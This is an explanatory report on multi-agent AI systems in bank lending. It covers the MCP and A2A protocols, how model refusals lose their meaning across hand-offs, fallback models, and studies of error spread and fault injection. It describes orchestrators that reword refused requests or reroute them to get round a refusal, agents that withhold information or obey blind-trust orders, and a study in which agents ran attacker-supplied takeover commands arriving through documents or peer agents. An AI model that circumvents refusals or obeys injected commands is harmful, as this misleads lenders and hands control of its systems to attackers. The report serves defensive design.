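Push notifications look like the best choice for a check that can take hours, provided the orchestrator also polls occasionally. If it relied on the webhook alone, it couldn't tell a lost notification from a slow analyst, and the decision agent would keep waiting for a result that already existed.

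### A subordinate tool and an independent peer

Lotfi and colleagues contrast the two standards mainly by trust. They describe an MCP server as a tool provider under the host's full control, and an A2A agent as an autonomous peer with a hidden internal state.

"Full control" is accurate for a server that the bank runs itself, such as one that offers its own scoring model, but too strong for the credit bureau's server. The bank's host controls which requests go to the bureau and what they contain, but it can't see what the bureau does with the data afterwards. The bureau's server could even run its own language model. The Model Context Protocol specification is more cautious about servers and requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

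The more reliable difference is who plans the work. With MCP, the bank's own model chooses each tool and writes the tool's inputs, so the bank can log every step. With A2A, the bank states what it wants and the remote agent chooses the steps, so the bank's log shows only requests, state changes and results. MCP also has no equivalent of A2A's "rejected" state, so when a policy stops a tool from running, the tool has to return an error.

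In practice the boundary is less sharp. An MCP tool can ask for more input, and an optional extension called Tasks lets it work in the background while the client polls for the result. Ghumare notes that an A2A agent will usually call MCP servers to do its own work. A bank that only wants to look up names on a list should probably use an MCP tool, which is easier to audit. Delegating to an agent makes more sense when the check needs follow-up questions, as it did for Jane Smith.

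### Ancestors and alternatives

Agents had message languages long before they ran on large language models. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) came from American defence-funded research in the early 1990s, and the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents followed it with FIPA-ACL later in the decade. Both label each message with the act it performs, such as asking or informing. FIPA-ACL has separate acts for refusing a request and for reporting that an attempt failed. The agents also needed a shared formal vocabulary for their subject, which took a lot of work to write. A2A can do without such a vocabulary because language models can read ordinary prose.

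Several newer protocols overlap with A2A. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) competed directly with A2A until it merged into it in August 2025, according to Ghumare. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source community project for agents that meet on the open internet, gives each agent an identity that others can verify without a central registry. Agora, from researchers at the University of Oxford, lets agents begin in natural language and agree on a stricter format for exchanges they repeat often. The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), from Ecma International, which also standardises JavaScript, defines a common envelope for natural-language messages. There are separate protocols for payments.

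### Who governs the standards

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June. Ghumare reports that A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. No single AI company now owns either of the two standards most likely to connect a bank's agents with outside services.

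MCP and A2A both have broad support, though the published figures don't show how many working systems use them. The MCP project reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, and Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A. Downloads include automated installations, and a company can endorse a standard without using it.

Version 1.0 of A2A became final on 12 March 2026, and Ghumare's guide still treated it as current in late August. Its differences from version 0.3 can stop two properly working agents from working together. Every request should state its A2A version in a header, and an agent must treat a request without a version number as 0.3. If the screening agent supported only 1.0, it would return an error to an orchestrator that left the number out, and the bakery's application would stop. The screening company could avoid this by supporting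 both versions, which A2A allows.

The MCP project now promises at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, which helps banks that may need months to test and approve a change. A2A keeps old names available until the next major version, but version 1.0 was a major version and changed many of them. According to a comparison from the Agentic AI Foundation, the method `message/send` became `SendMessage` and the state "submitted" became `TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED`. The other states changed in the same way. A monitoring rule that a bank wrote in 2025 to count tasks in the state "rejected" could therefore report zero under version 1.0 even if agents had declined tasks.

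## How a refusal is recorded, and how its meaning is lost

A refusal can also disappear from a bank's records because several programs handle it in turn and each rewrites it in its own format. If the screening agent's model refuses a request, the refusal starts as a response from the model's provider. The screening agent turns that response into an A2A task state, the orchestrator turns the state into a line in a summary, and the decision agent bases a lending decision on the summary.

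### What the model's provider returns

When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers stops a request, the response's `category` field contains one of five policy areas, such as "cyber" or "bio", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. If the refusal fits no named category, both the category and the accompanying explanation are null (empty). Programs should display the explanation but not search it for keywords, because its wording can change.

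Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger four of the five refusal categories. Its billing is a rough guide to which are reliable, because it charges for refusals that arrive before any output only in the three categories where it measures few false positives. Those three do not include "cyber" or the catch-all "general_harms". A refused request about a loan applicant would probably fall under "general_harms", so a bank should expect some of the refusals it receives to be mistaken.

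The remaining category, "reasoning_extraction", covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. A field named `reasoning` in the form the model fills in can trigger it, and a bank that has to explain its lending decisions could easily add one. Anthropic advises asking for a short explanation or the supporting evidence instead.

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* feature makes a model's answer follow a format defined by the developer. A refusal may not fit that format, so the feature provides a separate `refusal` field, which contains prose but no policy category. If a content filter interrupts the answer, the program receives the finish reason "content_filter" and possibly an incomplete answer.

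Google signals a block differently depending on the interface. In the interface that Google's *Safety settings* describes, a blocked request fails with HTTP error 400 and a code such as "safety" or "jailbreak". In the one that Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes, the filter empties the response and gives a finish reason, such as "SPII" for sensitive personal information. Customers can't adjust the SPII filter. In Google Cloud's sample code, a program that reads only the text of a blocked response gets `None`, which in Python means no value.

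A reply in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, explains that the older Gemini interface returns HTTP 200 for blocked requests. A bank that switched to the newer interface could see its error rate rise even if the models refused as often as before.

### Refusals written in prose

A model can also decline in an ordinary sentence. In *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer posted a response in which gpt-4o-mini, an older model, apologised and declined to help. The `refusal` field was null and the finish reason was "stop", as it would be for any finished answer. According to the thread, the field is for cases such as structured output, where the model can't write the refusal itself.

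A person immediately recognises a refusal written in prose. Software needs either a second model to classify the answer, which can make mistakes, or a list of phrases, which will miss a refusal worded as a polite suggestion to ask the compliance team. But prose can be more useful to the loan officer. If a model refuses to leave out the bakery's three worst months, it can explain that doing so would misstate the bakery's income, and she learns much more from that than from the label "general_harms".

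An empty answer is harder to interpret because it may not be a refusal. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes returns nothing after a tool result because the model has treated its turn as complete, and the response has the normal marker for a finished answer. A refusal can also produce an empty answer. One of Anthropic's code samples, which joins the pieces of a long answer, collects only text and checks only whether the model reached its length limit. It would therefore return an empty string if a classifier refused the request before any output. The sample is an illustration rather than production code, but developers copy such samples.

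Other software may rename the signal before an agent receives it. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, relabels Anthropic's "refusal" as "content_filter", according to the institute's *Fallbacks*. OpenAI uses the same label for an answer that its filter has interrupted. A bank that compared the two providers by counting this label would count different events for each.

### Tool errors and task states

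The Model Context Protocol project's list of errors has no separate class for refusals. If the credit bureau declined to release a report because it objected to the bank's purpose, its server would probably set `isError` to true, as it would for an outage, and only the accompanying text would differ.

The bank's own software can also produce errors, for example when it stops waiting for a reply. Model Context Protocol (2026) has no standard code for these errors and tells developers to keep them distinct from errors sent by the other side. Otherwise the log might show that the bureau turned down a request it never received.

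A2A has clearer states, but the remote agent's developers have to decide which one to use when a model refuses. If the screening company's program treated every HTTP 200 as a success, it could mark a refused task as completed and attach an empty result. Lotfi and colleagues emphasise that A2A hides the remote agent's inner workings, so the orchestrator also can't tell whether the screening agent itself declined or passed on another agent's refusal.

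The table below compares the signals. The advice on retries comes partly from the documentation and partly from what each signal implies.

| Signal | Reason given | Who declined | Does a retry make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude classifier refusal | Category and explanation, or null | The classifier of a named model | Rarely with the same model, often with another |
| GPT `refusal` field | Prose | The model | Only with a changed request |
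| Gemini error 400 | A short code and a message | Google's filter | Only with a changed input |
| Prose refusal from any model | Whatever the model wrote | The model, though no field marks the refusal | Only after someone has read the reason |
| MCP protocol error | Code and message | The server, if the error isn't local | After correcting the request |
| MCP `isError: true` | Usually prose | The server or its tool | Often after a bad input or an outage, not after a policy decision |
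| A2A rejected | Optional message | The remote agent, or one behind it | Only if the reason allows it, and as a new task |
| A2A failed | Optional message | Usually nobody | Often, as a new task |
| A2A canceled | Optional message | Usually the client that withdrew the task | Only if the client wants the result after all |
| A2A completed | None | Nobody, unless the result contains a refusal in prose | No, but the result needs checking |
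| A2A input required | A question | Nobody | The client answers within the same task |
| A2A authorization required | A request for permission | Nobody yet | The task continues once someone grants it |

### What FIPA-ACL kept apart

FIPA-ACL, the agent language from the 1990s, had a `not-understood` message as well as `refuse` and `failure`. An agent sent `not-understood` when it could not interpret a message. All three had a place for the reason and for the action or message concerned.

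A2A's "rejected" and "failed" task states correspond roughly to `refuse` and `failure` in FIPA-ACL. A2A has no task state for a misunderstanding, so an agent that can't make sense of a request has to ask a question or end the task. In FIPA-ACL, an agent could send `refuse` because it was unwilling to act or because it lacked the information or permission to. The receiver had to read the reason to tell which, but the message format made the reason a standard part of the reply.

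### How the bakery's owners appear to pass a check that nobody ran

Suppose the screening company's agent runs on a Claude model, and a classifier wrongly blocks the search for Jane Smith's former names. The refusal passes through four programs.

| Step | What the program produces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider responds | "refusal", category "general_harms", an explanation and no content | Nothing |
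| The screening agent ends the task | `TASK_STATE_REJECTED`, "Unable to process" | The category and the explanation |
| The orchestrator summarises | "Screening: nothing returned" and an empty list of matches | The fact that the agent declined |
| The decision agent drafts | "No sanctions match. Recommend approval." | The fact that nobody checked the owners |

None of the first three entries is false. The serious loss occurs at the third step, where the orchestrator's model fills in a form for the decision agent:

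```json
{
  "company_id": "B-20417",
  "sanctions_matches": [],
  "note": "Screening: nothing returned"
}
```

The bank's developers had told the model to leave a field empty if it had nothing to enter. OpenAI suggests a similar instruction for input that doesn't fit the task, because a model that must fill in a form may otherwise invent the values. That is sensible advice, but a successful check that finds no match also produces an empty list. If *f* is the rule that turns the outcome of the screening into an entry on the form, then

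*f*(no match) = *f*(declined) = [ ].

An agent that sees only this entry can't tell which outcome produced it, however capable its model is. The note is a weak clue, but the decision agent can easily read "nothing returned" as "no matches returned".

A separate `status` field would have prevented the mistake:

```json
{
  "company_id": "B-20417",
  "sanctions_check": {
    "status": "TASK_STATE_REJECTED",
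    "declined_by": "Sanctions Screening Agent",
    "reason": "Unable to process",
    "names_checked": 0,
    "matches": null
  }
}
```

Ordinary code should copy the status from the A2A task so that no model can paraphrase it. The bank can then start the decision agent only if the status is "completed" and `names_checked` is 2. The second condition catches a refusal that the screening company has wrongly marked as completed. Changing the empty list to null would not be enough, because a common Python test treats both as empty. If all suppliers shared a refusal format, each bank would not have to invent these fields.

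### Doubt gets lost too

An agent may also answer while unsure, and that doubt can disappear at a hand-off in much the same way. *Lost in Communication* calls this "vanishing uncertainty". In its experiment, a sub-agent answered a question and an orchestrator relayed the reply. The researchers applied four standard measures of uncertainty to both agents, using three models whose weights anyone can download. The tasks involved recalling facts learned in training, estimating sizes or quantities, and using tools.

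The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the sub-agent's, even when the experiment fixed the content that the orchestrator relayed. This makes sense because such measures assess a model's confidence in its own output, and an orchestrator can confidently copy an answer that was a guess. A bank that monitored only the orchestrator's confidence could miss a sub-agent's doubt about a possible sanctions match. The study measured uncertainty, not refusals, so it doesn't show how often an orchestrator fails to pass on a refusal.

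*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the formats that agents exchange. A search query or a completed form records what an agent chose, but not whether it nearly chose something else. The next agent then trusts the choice more than it should. Adding a signal of the first agent's uncertainty reduced the next agent's overconfidence for every model tested.

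They argue that a single confidence score doesn't show why an answer is doubtful or what to do about it, and they propose attaching information from the first model's internal state instead. This might work among agents that one company runs, but it is a poor fit for the bakery example because the screening company wants to keep its agent's internals private and a bank examiner can't read them anyway.

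Scores are also less useful when they aren't calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance don't happen about 70% of the time. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* found that agents solving mazes together did better when they exchanged calibrated probabilities instead of chosen actions, but the advantage could disappear when the probabilities were biased. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) proposes estimating the risk of error in each agent's output during a run, including risk inherited from earlier outputs. This could help a bank find a doubtful step before the decision agent acts on it.

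Sometimes the information never leaves the agent that has it. *Communication Boundary Failures in Multi-Agent Language Models* studies how an agent chooses whether to act, yield or send a message to a particular recipient. An agent can choose wrongly even if its message is fluent and correctly formatted. One of the paper's five failure types involves judging messages by how informative they are in general. "Nothing returned" sounds uninformative, but the loan decision may depend on what it means. In the paper's tests, choosing messages by their relevance to the recipient's decision worked better. The paper's examples of these failures are synthetic, so they show that the failures can happen but not how common they are.

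A useful report also needs more than a status. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tested reports in which a sub-agent described its state, requested a change and supplied evidence from its tools. Removing any of the three lowered success on GAIA2, a set of test tasks for agents, and removing the evidence lowered it most. Each result is an average of only two runs, so the ranking is tentative. But the ranking fits the loan example, where the wording of the screening agent's original request would help the orchestrator see that the refusal was a mistake.

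### Retries and fallback models

An orchestrator that recognises a refusal may try to get around it. Anthropic can automatically switch the request to another Claude model, which is called fallback. By default, Anthropic chooses the model according to the refusal's category, and the refusal stands if it recommends no model for that category. Developers can instead choose up to three fallback models themselves.

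Anthropic sets safeguards for each model according to its capability, so a less capable model may be allowed to answer a question that a stronger one refuses. This is reasonable when the danger depends on the model's skill, as it does with writing malicious software. It makes less sense when the answer itself is the problem, as with a customer's medical history, which is private whichever model discloses it.

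Adding fallback models also makes the whole system more permissive. If model *i* refuses a certain kind of request with probability *rᵢ*, and the models' decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them answers is

*P* = 1 − *r*₁*r*₂…*rₙ*.

Suppose four models each refuse 95% of the requests they should refuse, and a request refused by one model passes to the next. A single model would answer 5% of these requests, while the chain of four would answer about 19%. The chain also helps legitimate requests get answered. If each model wrongly refuses 2% of them, all four would refuse almost none. In reality the models probably make similar mistakes, so both effects would be smaller.

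Only a classifier's refusal triggers Anthropic's fallback. If the credit-analysis agent's model declines in prose to leave out three months of income, that refusal stands unless the bank's own software retries the request. An orchestrator could easily do so, because its task is to finish the analysis. It might reword the request as a "seasonal adjustment" or give it to an agent that can't see the earlier refusal. No single step would look like a decision to override the refusal, but the bank would still get the misleading figure.

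Error messages can encourage agents to retry refused requests. Google's sample message for a blocked request ends with "Please modify your input and retry." A developer would read this as a suggestion to find out what went wrong, but an agent that receives it as text may keep rewording the request until it passes the filter.

Fallback also makes some refusals depend on how busy the system is. If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, Anthropic returns the original refusal, so the same request could succeed at night and fail at noon. In that case, the response may include a `recommended_model` field that names a model to try directly. An orchestrator that ignores this field would treat a refusal caused by limited capacity as final.

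When fallback succeeds, the response names the model that answered and normally includes a block recording which model declined and why. But for about an hour afterward, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. Responses to those requests don't include the block, because no model declined that turn. The bank can still find the change in the usage record and the `model` field, and it should log both. Otherwise it might attribute a credit analysis to a model it had tested for that work when the fallback model wrote it.

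## How one agent's error spreads to the others

The bakery's owners appeared to pass a sanctions check that nobody ran, because the decision agent treated an empty list as a clean result. Ordinary mistakes spread in much the same way. Suppose the intake agent reads the bakery's turnover as 910,000 dollars when the bank statement says 410,000. The credit-analysis agent correctly works out how much debt a business with a turnover of 910,000 can carry, and the decision agent drafts a sensible approval from that analysis. Because of the intake agent's mistake alone, the bank is about to lend to a business with less than half the turnover it believes.

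### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step is correct with probability *p*, and an error at one step makes errors elsewhere neither more nor less likely. If the result is right only when every step is right, the probabilities multiply:

*P*(correct) = *p*ⁿ.

If an application goes through five steps that are each 95% reliable, the chance that it contains no errors is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Nearly one application in four would contain an error, although every agent looks dependable when tested alone. With ten steps, the chance of an error-free application falls to about 60%.

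Now add a checker after each step that catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors. A step stays wrong only if the agent errs and the checker misses it, so

*P*(correct) = (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

If the checker fixes 80% of errors, the error rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and all five steps are correct about 95% of the time.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) expresses the same idea with an amplification factor, which is the group's probability of failure divided by a single agent's. When errors are independent and unchecked, this factor can't exceed the number of agents. It is about 4.5 for the five unchecked steps above. With the checker it is just under 1, so the whole chain fails about as often as one agent working on one step.

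If this checker also wrongly changes 1% of the steps that were already right, the chain's success rate falls from 95% to 91%. Once it wrongly changes slightly more than 4% of them, it adds more errors than it removes.

The formula is pessimistic in one respect because it assumes that any error makes the final result wrong. A misspelt street name in the bakery's file probably won't change the loan decision. A later agent may also drop a false claim when it rewrites what it received, though it may drop a true one too.

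### When agents make the same mistake

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. If all the agents struggle with the same badly scanned statements, their errors will cluster in the same applications. In a simple chain, this clustering leaves more applications entirely correct. If five agents always failed together on the same 5% of applications, the chain would succeed 95% of the time instead of 77%.

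Checks and votes catch fewer errors when agents make the same mistakes. If three agents are each wrong on 5% of applications and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 0.7%. If all three are instead wrong together on 4% of applications, and each makes separate mistakes on roughly another 1%, each agent is as accurate as before. But the majority is now wrong on about 4%, so a bank paying for three agents gets little more protection than one would give.

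*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces false agreement to two causes. Agents with the same base model, training history or prompts tend to make correlated errors. Agents also conform to the apparent majority view, and each one that does makes the apparent majority larger.

A bank could reduce the correlation by running its checking agent on a model from another company. This won't help unless the checking agent reads the turnover from the bank statement itself, because if it uses the intake agent's form, both models will start from 910,000 dollars.

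### What goes wrong in recorded runs

The best-known catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts studied 150 traces, or complete records of what the agents wrote and did during a run, from five frameworks. They did not fix the categories in advance, and each spent more than 20 hours on the traces. Three annotators then independently labelled 15 traces in batches of five, revising the definitions whenever they disagreed. By the end, their agreement averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

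OpenAI's o1 model then applied the labels to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Its agreement with the human experts was lower, at 0.77, and it found 77% of the failures they had marked.

| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
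| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages are shares of all the failures found, so they don't show how often a run fails. Each of the seven systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of its tasks. Other versions of the breakdown circulate, and a diagram of the method in the same paper has 37%, 31% and 31% for the three groups.

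Withholding information is the rarest of the 14 failure modes. In the paper's example, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent looked up the instructions, which said that the username was a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor never asked why, and the attempts kept failing. Both agents worked within one framework and wrote ordinary English, so Cemri and colleagues doubt that standards such as MCP and A2A will fix this kind of failure. A standard message format has a place for the explanation, but the agent still has to recognise that the other agent needs it.

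Agents often checked work superficially, even when prompted to be thorough. In one software-writing system, a chess program passed review because the code compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. Adding a check that the program served its overall purpose raised task success by 15.6%. In a bank, a credit memo could similarly pass review because every field was filled in, even if nobody had checked that the contents were correct.

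MAST is of limited use to a bank because it covered programming, mathematics and general assistance tasks, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of that age or older. None of the tasks were in banking, although one of its lead authors works at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Newer models probably repeat fewer steps. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models won't be enough to prevent the failures, because many of them come from how designers divide the work. Their interventions partly support this. Clearer role descriptions alone raised one system's success rate by 9.4% with the same model, but many tasks still failed.

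*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 specific types of failure within broader categories. A random sample of 50 runs contained every broad category but only 81% of the specific types, and finding 95% took 500 runs. Misread tool results and an agent's refusal to revise its view were among the slowest types to appear. A bank would therefore benefit from reviewing 50 failed loan applications, but not finding a rare and expensive failure among them would be little evidence that it doesn't occur.

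A general catalogue also lacks categories specific to one line of work, such as "approved an owner nobody had screened". AdaMAST, the method in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), derives categories from each system's traces and keeps them only if independent annotators apply them consistently to new traces. On the TRAIL benchmark, AdaMAST's categories matched experts' labels better than the benchmark's own hand-written categories did.

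### Planting faults on purpose

Recorded failures leave out cases where one agent made a mistake and another fixed it. To study recovery, researchers cause a known fault and watch what follows, a method called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 types of fault into three systems. They altered prompts, rewrote agents' outputs before delivery, and copied or misdirected messages. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends faulty reasoning back for revision. In Camel, two agents shop together on a simulated website. Each system ran once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3, an open model that scored lower on every task before any faults. The robustness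 score is the share of previously solved tasks that the system still solves with the fault present:

| Injected fault | MetaGPT (sequence) | Table-Critic (revision loop) |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Confused roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| An order to trust another agent blindly | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | At most 14% | 17–41% |
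| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | Over 93% | Not tested |

The revision loop did much better than the sequence, as expected from the compounding formula. But one system wrote programs while the other read tables, so some of the gap may come from the tasks. The result for faulty messages is easier to trust. MetaGPT uses ordinary code to discard duplicates and break loops, so it doesn't rely on a model to detect the problem.

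When the researchers removed essential information from an agent's output, MetaGPT, whose agents work in sequence, still completed more than 90% of its tasks, because later agents could find the missing facts in a shared message pool. Camel has no such pool and completed about 67%. In the bakery's case, a shared record would let the decision agent find the correct turnover even if the credit-analysis agent had left it out, but it would also spread an incorrect figure.

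In a blind-trust test, Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to accept another agent's work without checking it, and then planted errors in that work. GPT-5 obeyed, and the system failed nearly all its tasks. DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the order and checked anyway. A developer could easily create the same fault by accident, for example by telling one agent to treat another's numbers as final to settle a disagreement between them. Jia and colleagues conclude that agents should follow instructions conditionally and stop when they meet a contradiction. That may help, but a bank would be unwise to rely on a model to ignore a bad instruction. It would be safer to run the check in code that no prompt can switch off.

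Agents that noticed a fault didn't always finish the task. In MetaGPT with GPT-5, the agents reacted to every vague instruction, but they resolved the problem in only 31% of cases and finished only 2% of the tasks. This part of the test is harsh, because after the researchers changed "sort by revenue descending" to "organize the data appropriately", no agent could know the intended order without asking, and some systems gave agents no way to ask. An agent that processes loans needs to be able to ask a person what an unclear instruction means.

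### From a false claim to a shared belief

A false claim can also become more convincing as it spreads. If the intake agent writes $910,000 into the shared memory and the credit-analysis agent repeats it in a summary, the decision agent sees the figure twice. The repetition looks like confirmation, but both entries come from one misread page. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies three routes for such errors: messages, shared memory and the document collections that agents search. It recommends recording where each claim came from, which would show the decision agent that both entries have the same source.

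*From Spark to Fire* (2026) formally defines false consensus, the end state of an error's spread. Let *S*(*t*) measure how widely the agents have adopted a single false claim by round *t*. The system has reached false consensus if *S*(*t*) rises above a chosen threshold *τ* and stays there for a set number of consecutive rounds. The requirement that it stay there excludes mistakes that the agents soon correct.

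The paper also separates false claims about the world from claims that misreport a source. The intake agent misreports a source if it writes "turnover of 910,000 dollars, according to the bank statement" when the statement shows a different figure. A bank can catch this kind of error more easily, because software can compare the number with the document. If the bakery's owner had inflated the statement, the comparison would not reveal it.

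An agent can spread a false claim without repeating it. The "consensus pollution rate" in *AgentCollabBench* (2026) therefore also counts agents that rely on a false premise without stating it. An approval letter that never mentions turnover can still depend on the wrong figure, so a search of the log for "910,000" would miss the letter. The benchmark also tests whether necessary information survives several hand-offs. In one of its examples, the first agent states a compliance rule correctly, the second paraphrases it ambiguously and the third drops it.

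An error can spread between agents without an attacker. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that all try to answer correctly. In debates among three or five agents, some receive a false passage labelled as extra information, while the others receive only the question. A bank creates similar conditions when one agent reads an outdated policy document that the others never see.

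### How far each arrangement amplifies errors

An agent's position in the graph affects how much damage its errors do. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* introduced mistakes into agents' responses in six systems and four kinds of task. Performance fell least, by 5.5%, in a hierarchy where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other. It fell by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures.

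*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful comparison of a single agent with groups. It tests 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, using the same tools and prompts throughout. It also matches their computing budgets, so that a group can't do better merely by doing more work. The study covers four kinds of group. In a centralised group, an orchestrator directs sub-agents. In a hybrid group, the sub-agents can also send one another some messages. In a decentralised group, every agent is connected to every other, and they debate in rounds. In an independent group, the agents work separately, and a final program joins their answers without comparing them.

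Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised agents 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text of the traces, of the extra computation that coordination failures cause. They don't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Groups of agents typically failed tasks at only 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

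Even that average hides a large difference between tasks. The table shows the factors given by the same division of success rates for two of the task sets. Finance Agent tests the work of an entry-level financial analyst, and PlanCraft tests planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft. A factor below 1 means the group failed less often than the single agent.

| Arrangement | Finance Agent: success | Finance Agent: error factor | PlanCraft: success | PlanCraft: error factor |
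|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 35% | 1 | 57% | 1 |
| Independent | 55% | 0.69 | 17% | 1.92 |
| Centralised | 63% | 0.57 | 28% | 1.66 |
| Decentralised | 61% | 0.60 | 33% | 1.55 |
| Hybrid | 60% | 0.61 | 35% | 1.51 |

Every group of agents did better than the single agent at finance but worse at Minecraft. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how the tasks are structured. A question about a merger can be split into parts, such as regulatory filings and news, that agents can research at the same time. Making an object in Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last, and the extra agents used their budget to look up things that a single agent could already see.

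In the bakery's application, screening the owners and reading the credit report can happen in parallel. But the loan decision depends on the repayment estimate, which depends on the turnover. Splitting that sequence among three agents mostly creates more chances for an error in the figures. A bank could reasonably give the whole sequence to one agent and delegate only the screening.

The finance result deserves some caution. The best arrangement still failed more than a third of the tasks, which is far from what a lender needs. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The strongest models they used, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old. A single agent running a current model probably exceeds that level on more kinds of work, so groups may now have less of an advantage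 in finance.

### Whether debate corrects mistakes

Some results suggest that letting agents criticise one another helps contain errors. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* added two defences, a procedure that lets each agent challenge the others' outputs and an inspector agent that reviews and corrects messages. They recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents had made. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested groups with Byzantine faults, in which a faulty member may send the others anything at all. It found agents built on language models more reliable than traditional software agents in various network arrangements. This may be because an agent that can read a message has some chance of noticing that it makes no sense.

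The content of agents' messages also affects performance. When Chun and Ahmed deleted the reasoning or the verification from messages, performance fell significantly. Restoring the important kinds of information recovered up to 86.2% of failed cases. Agents that exchange only answers can take a vote, but they have little basis for debating which answer is right. The size of the effect, like Chun and Ahmed's counts of message types, may not carry over to a bank's agents.

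Other evidence is less favourable to debate. Kim and colleagues cite work by Smit and colleagues in which debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, a method that samples several answers from one model and keeps the most common, without any messages between agents.

The finance results from Kim and colleagues suggest something similar. Debating agents raised the success rate from 35% to 61%, but independent agents that never exchanged a message reached 55%, so about three quarters of the gain came without any debate. In web research, however, independent agents reached only about 21%, well below the single agent's 32%, while debating agents reached 35%. Comparing findings seems to matter more when agents have to piece an answer together from several websites.

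Debate can also remove a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents seeking consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates, which is a poor compromise when one estimate is wrong. If one agent puts the bakery's turnover at 410,000 dollars and another at 910,000, they may agree on 660,000, a figure that appears in no document. These individual cases don't show how often debate has this effect, but they fit the concern about conformity.

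Debate is most likely to help when at least one agent has evidence that the others lack and the rules require the others to look at it. If the agents share a model and a misread figure, they could argue for many rounds about whether the bakery can afford its ovens without rechecking the bank statement.

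## Requests refused from a person but carried out for another agent

Agents can pass on harmful requests as well as mistakes. The credit-analysis agent may refuse a person who asks it to leave out the bakery's three worst months, but the same request could come from a peer, meaning any other agent in the system that sends it messages. If the agent refuses people but obeys peers, an attacker can send the request through the intake agent, which reads whatever applicants upload.

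### One command, three senders

*The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models from mid-2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model ran an agent that could execute commands on a computer. The researchers tried to make the agent install software that would give an attacker control of the machine. They gave the command directly as a user, hid it in a document that the agent searched for an ordinary user, or sent it through a peer agent.

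In the paper's tests, 94.4% of the models were vulnerable to instructions from the user, 83.3% to instructions in the document and 100% to instructions from the peer agent. The paper concludes that models apply different security standards depending on who sends an instruction. Its first version, which covered 17 models, had very different numbers. The last column of the table counts every combination of model and prompt in the current version's detailed results, rather than models.

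| Source of the command | Vulnerable models, first version | Vulnerable models, current version | Successful combinations, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 41.2% | 94.4% | About 74% |
| Retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% | About 58% |
| Peer agent | 82.4% | 100% | About 81% |

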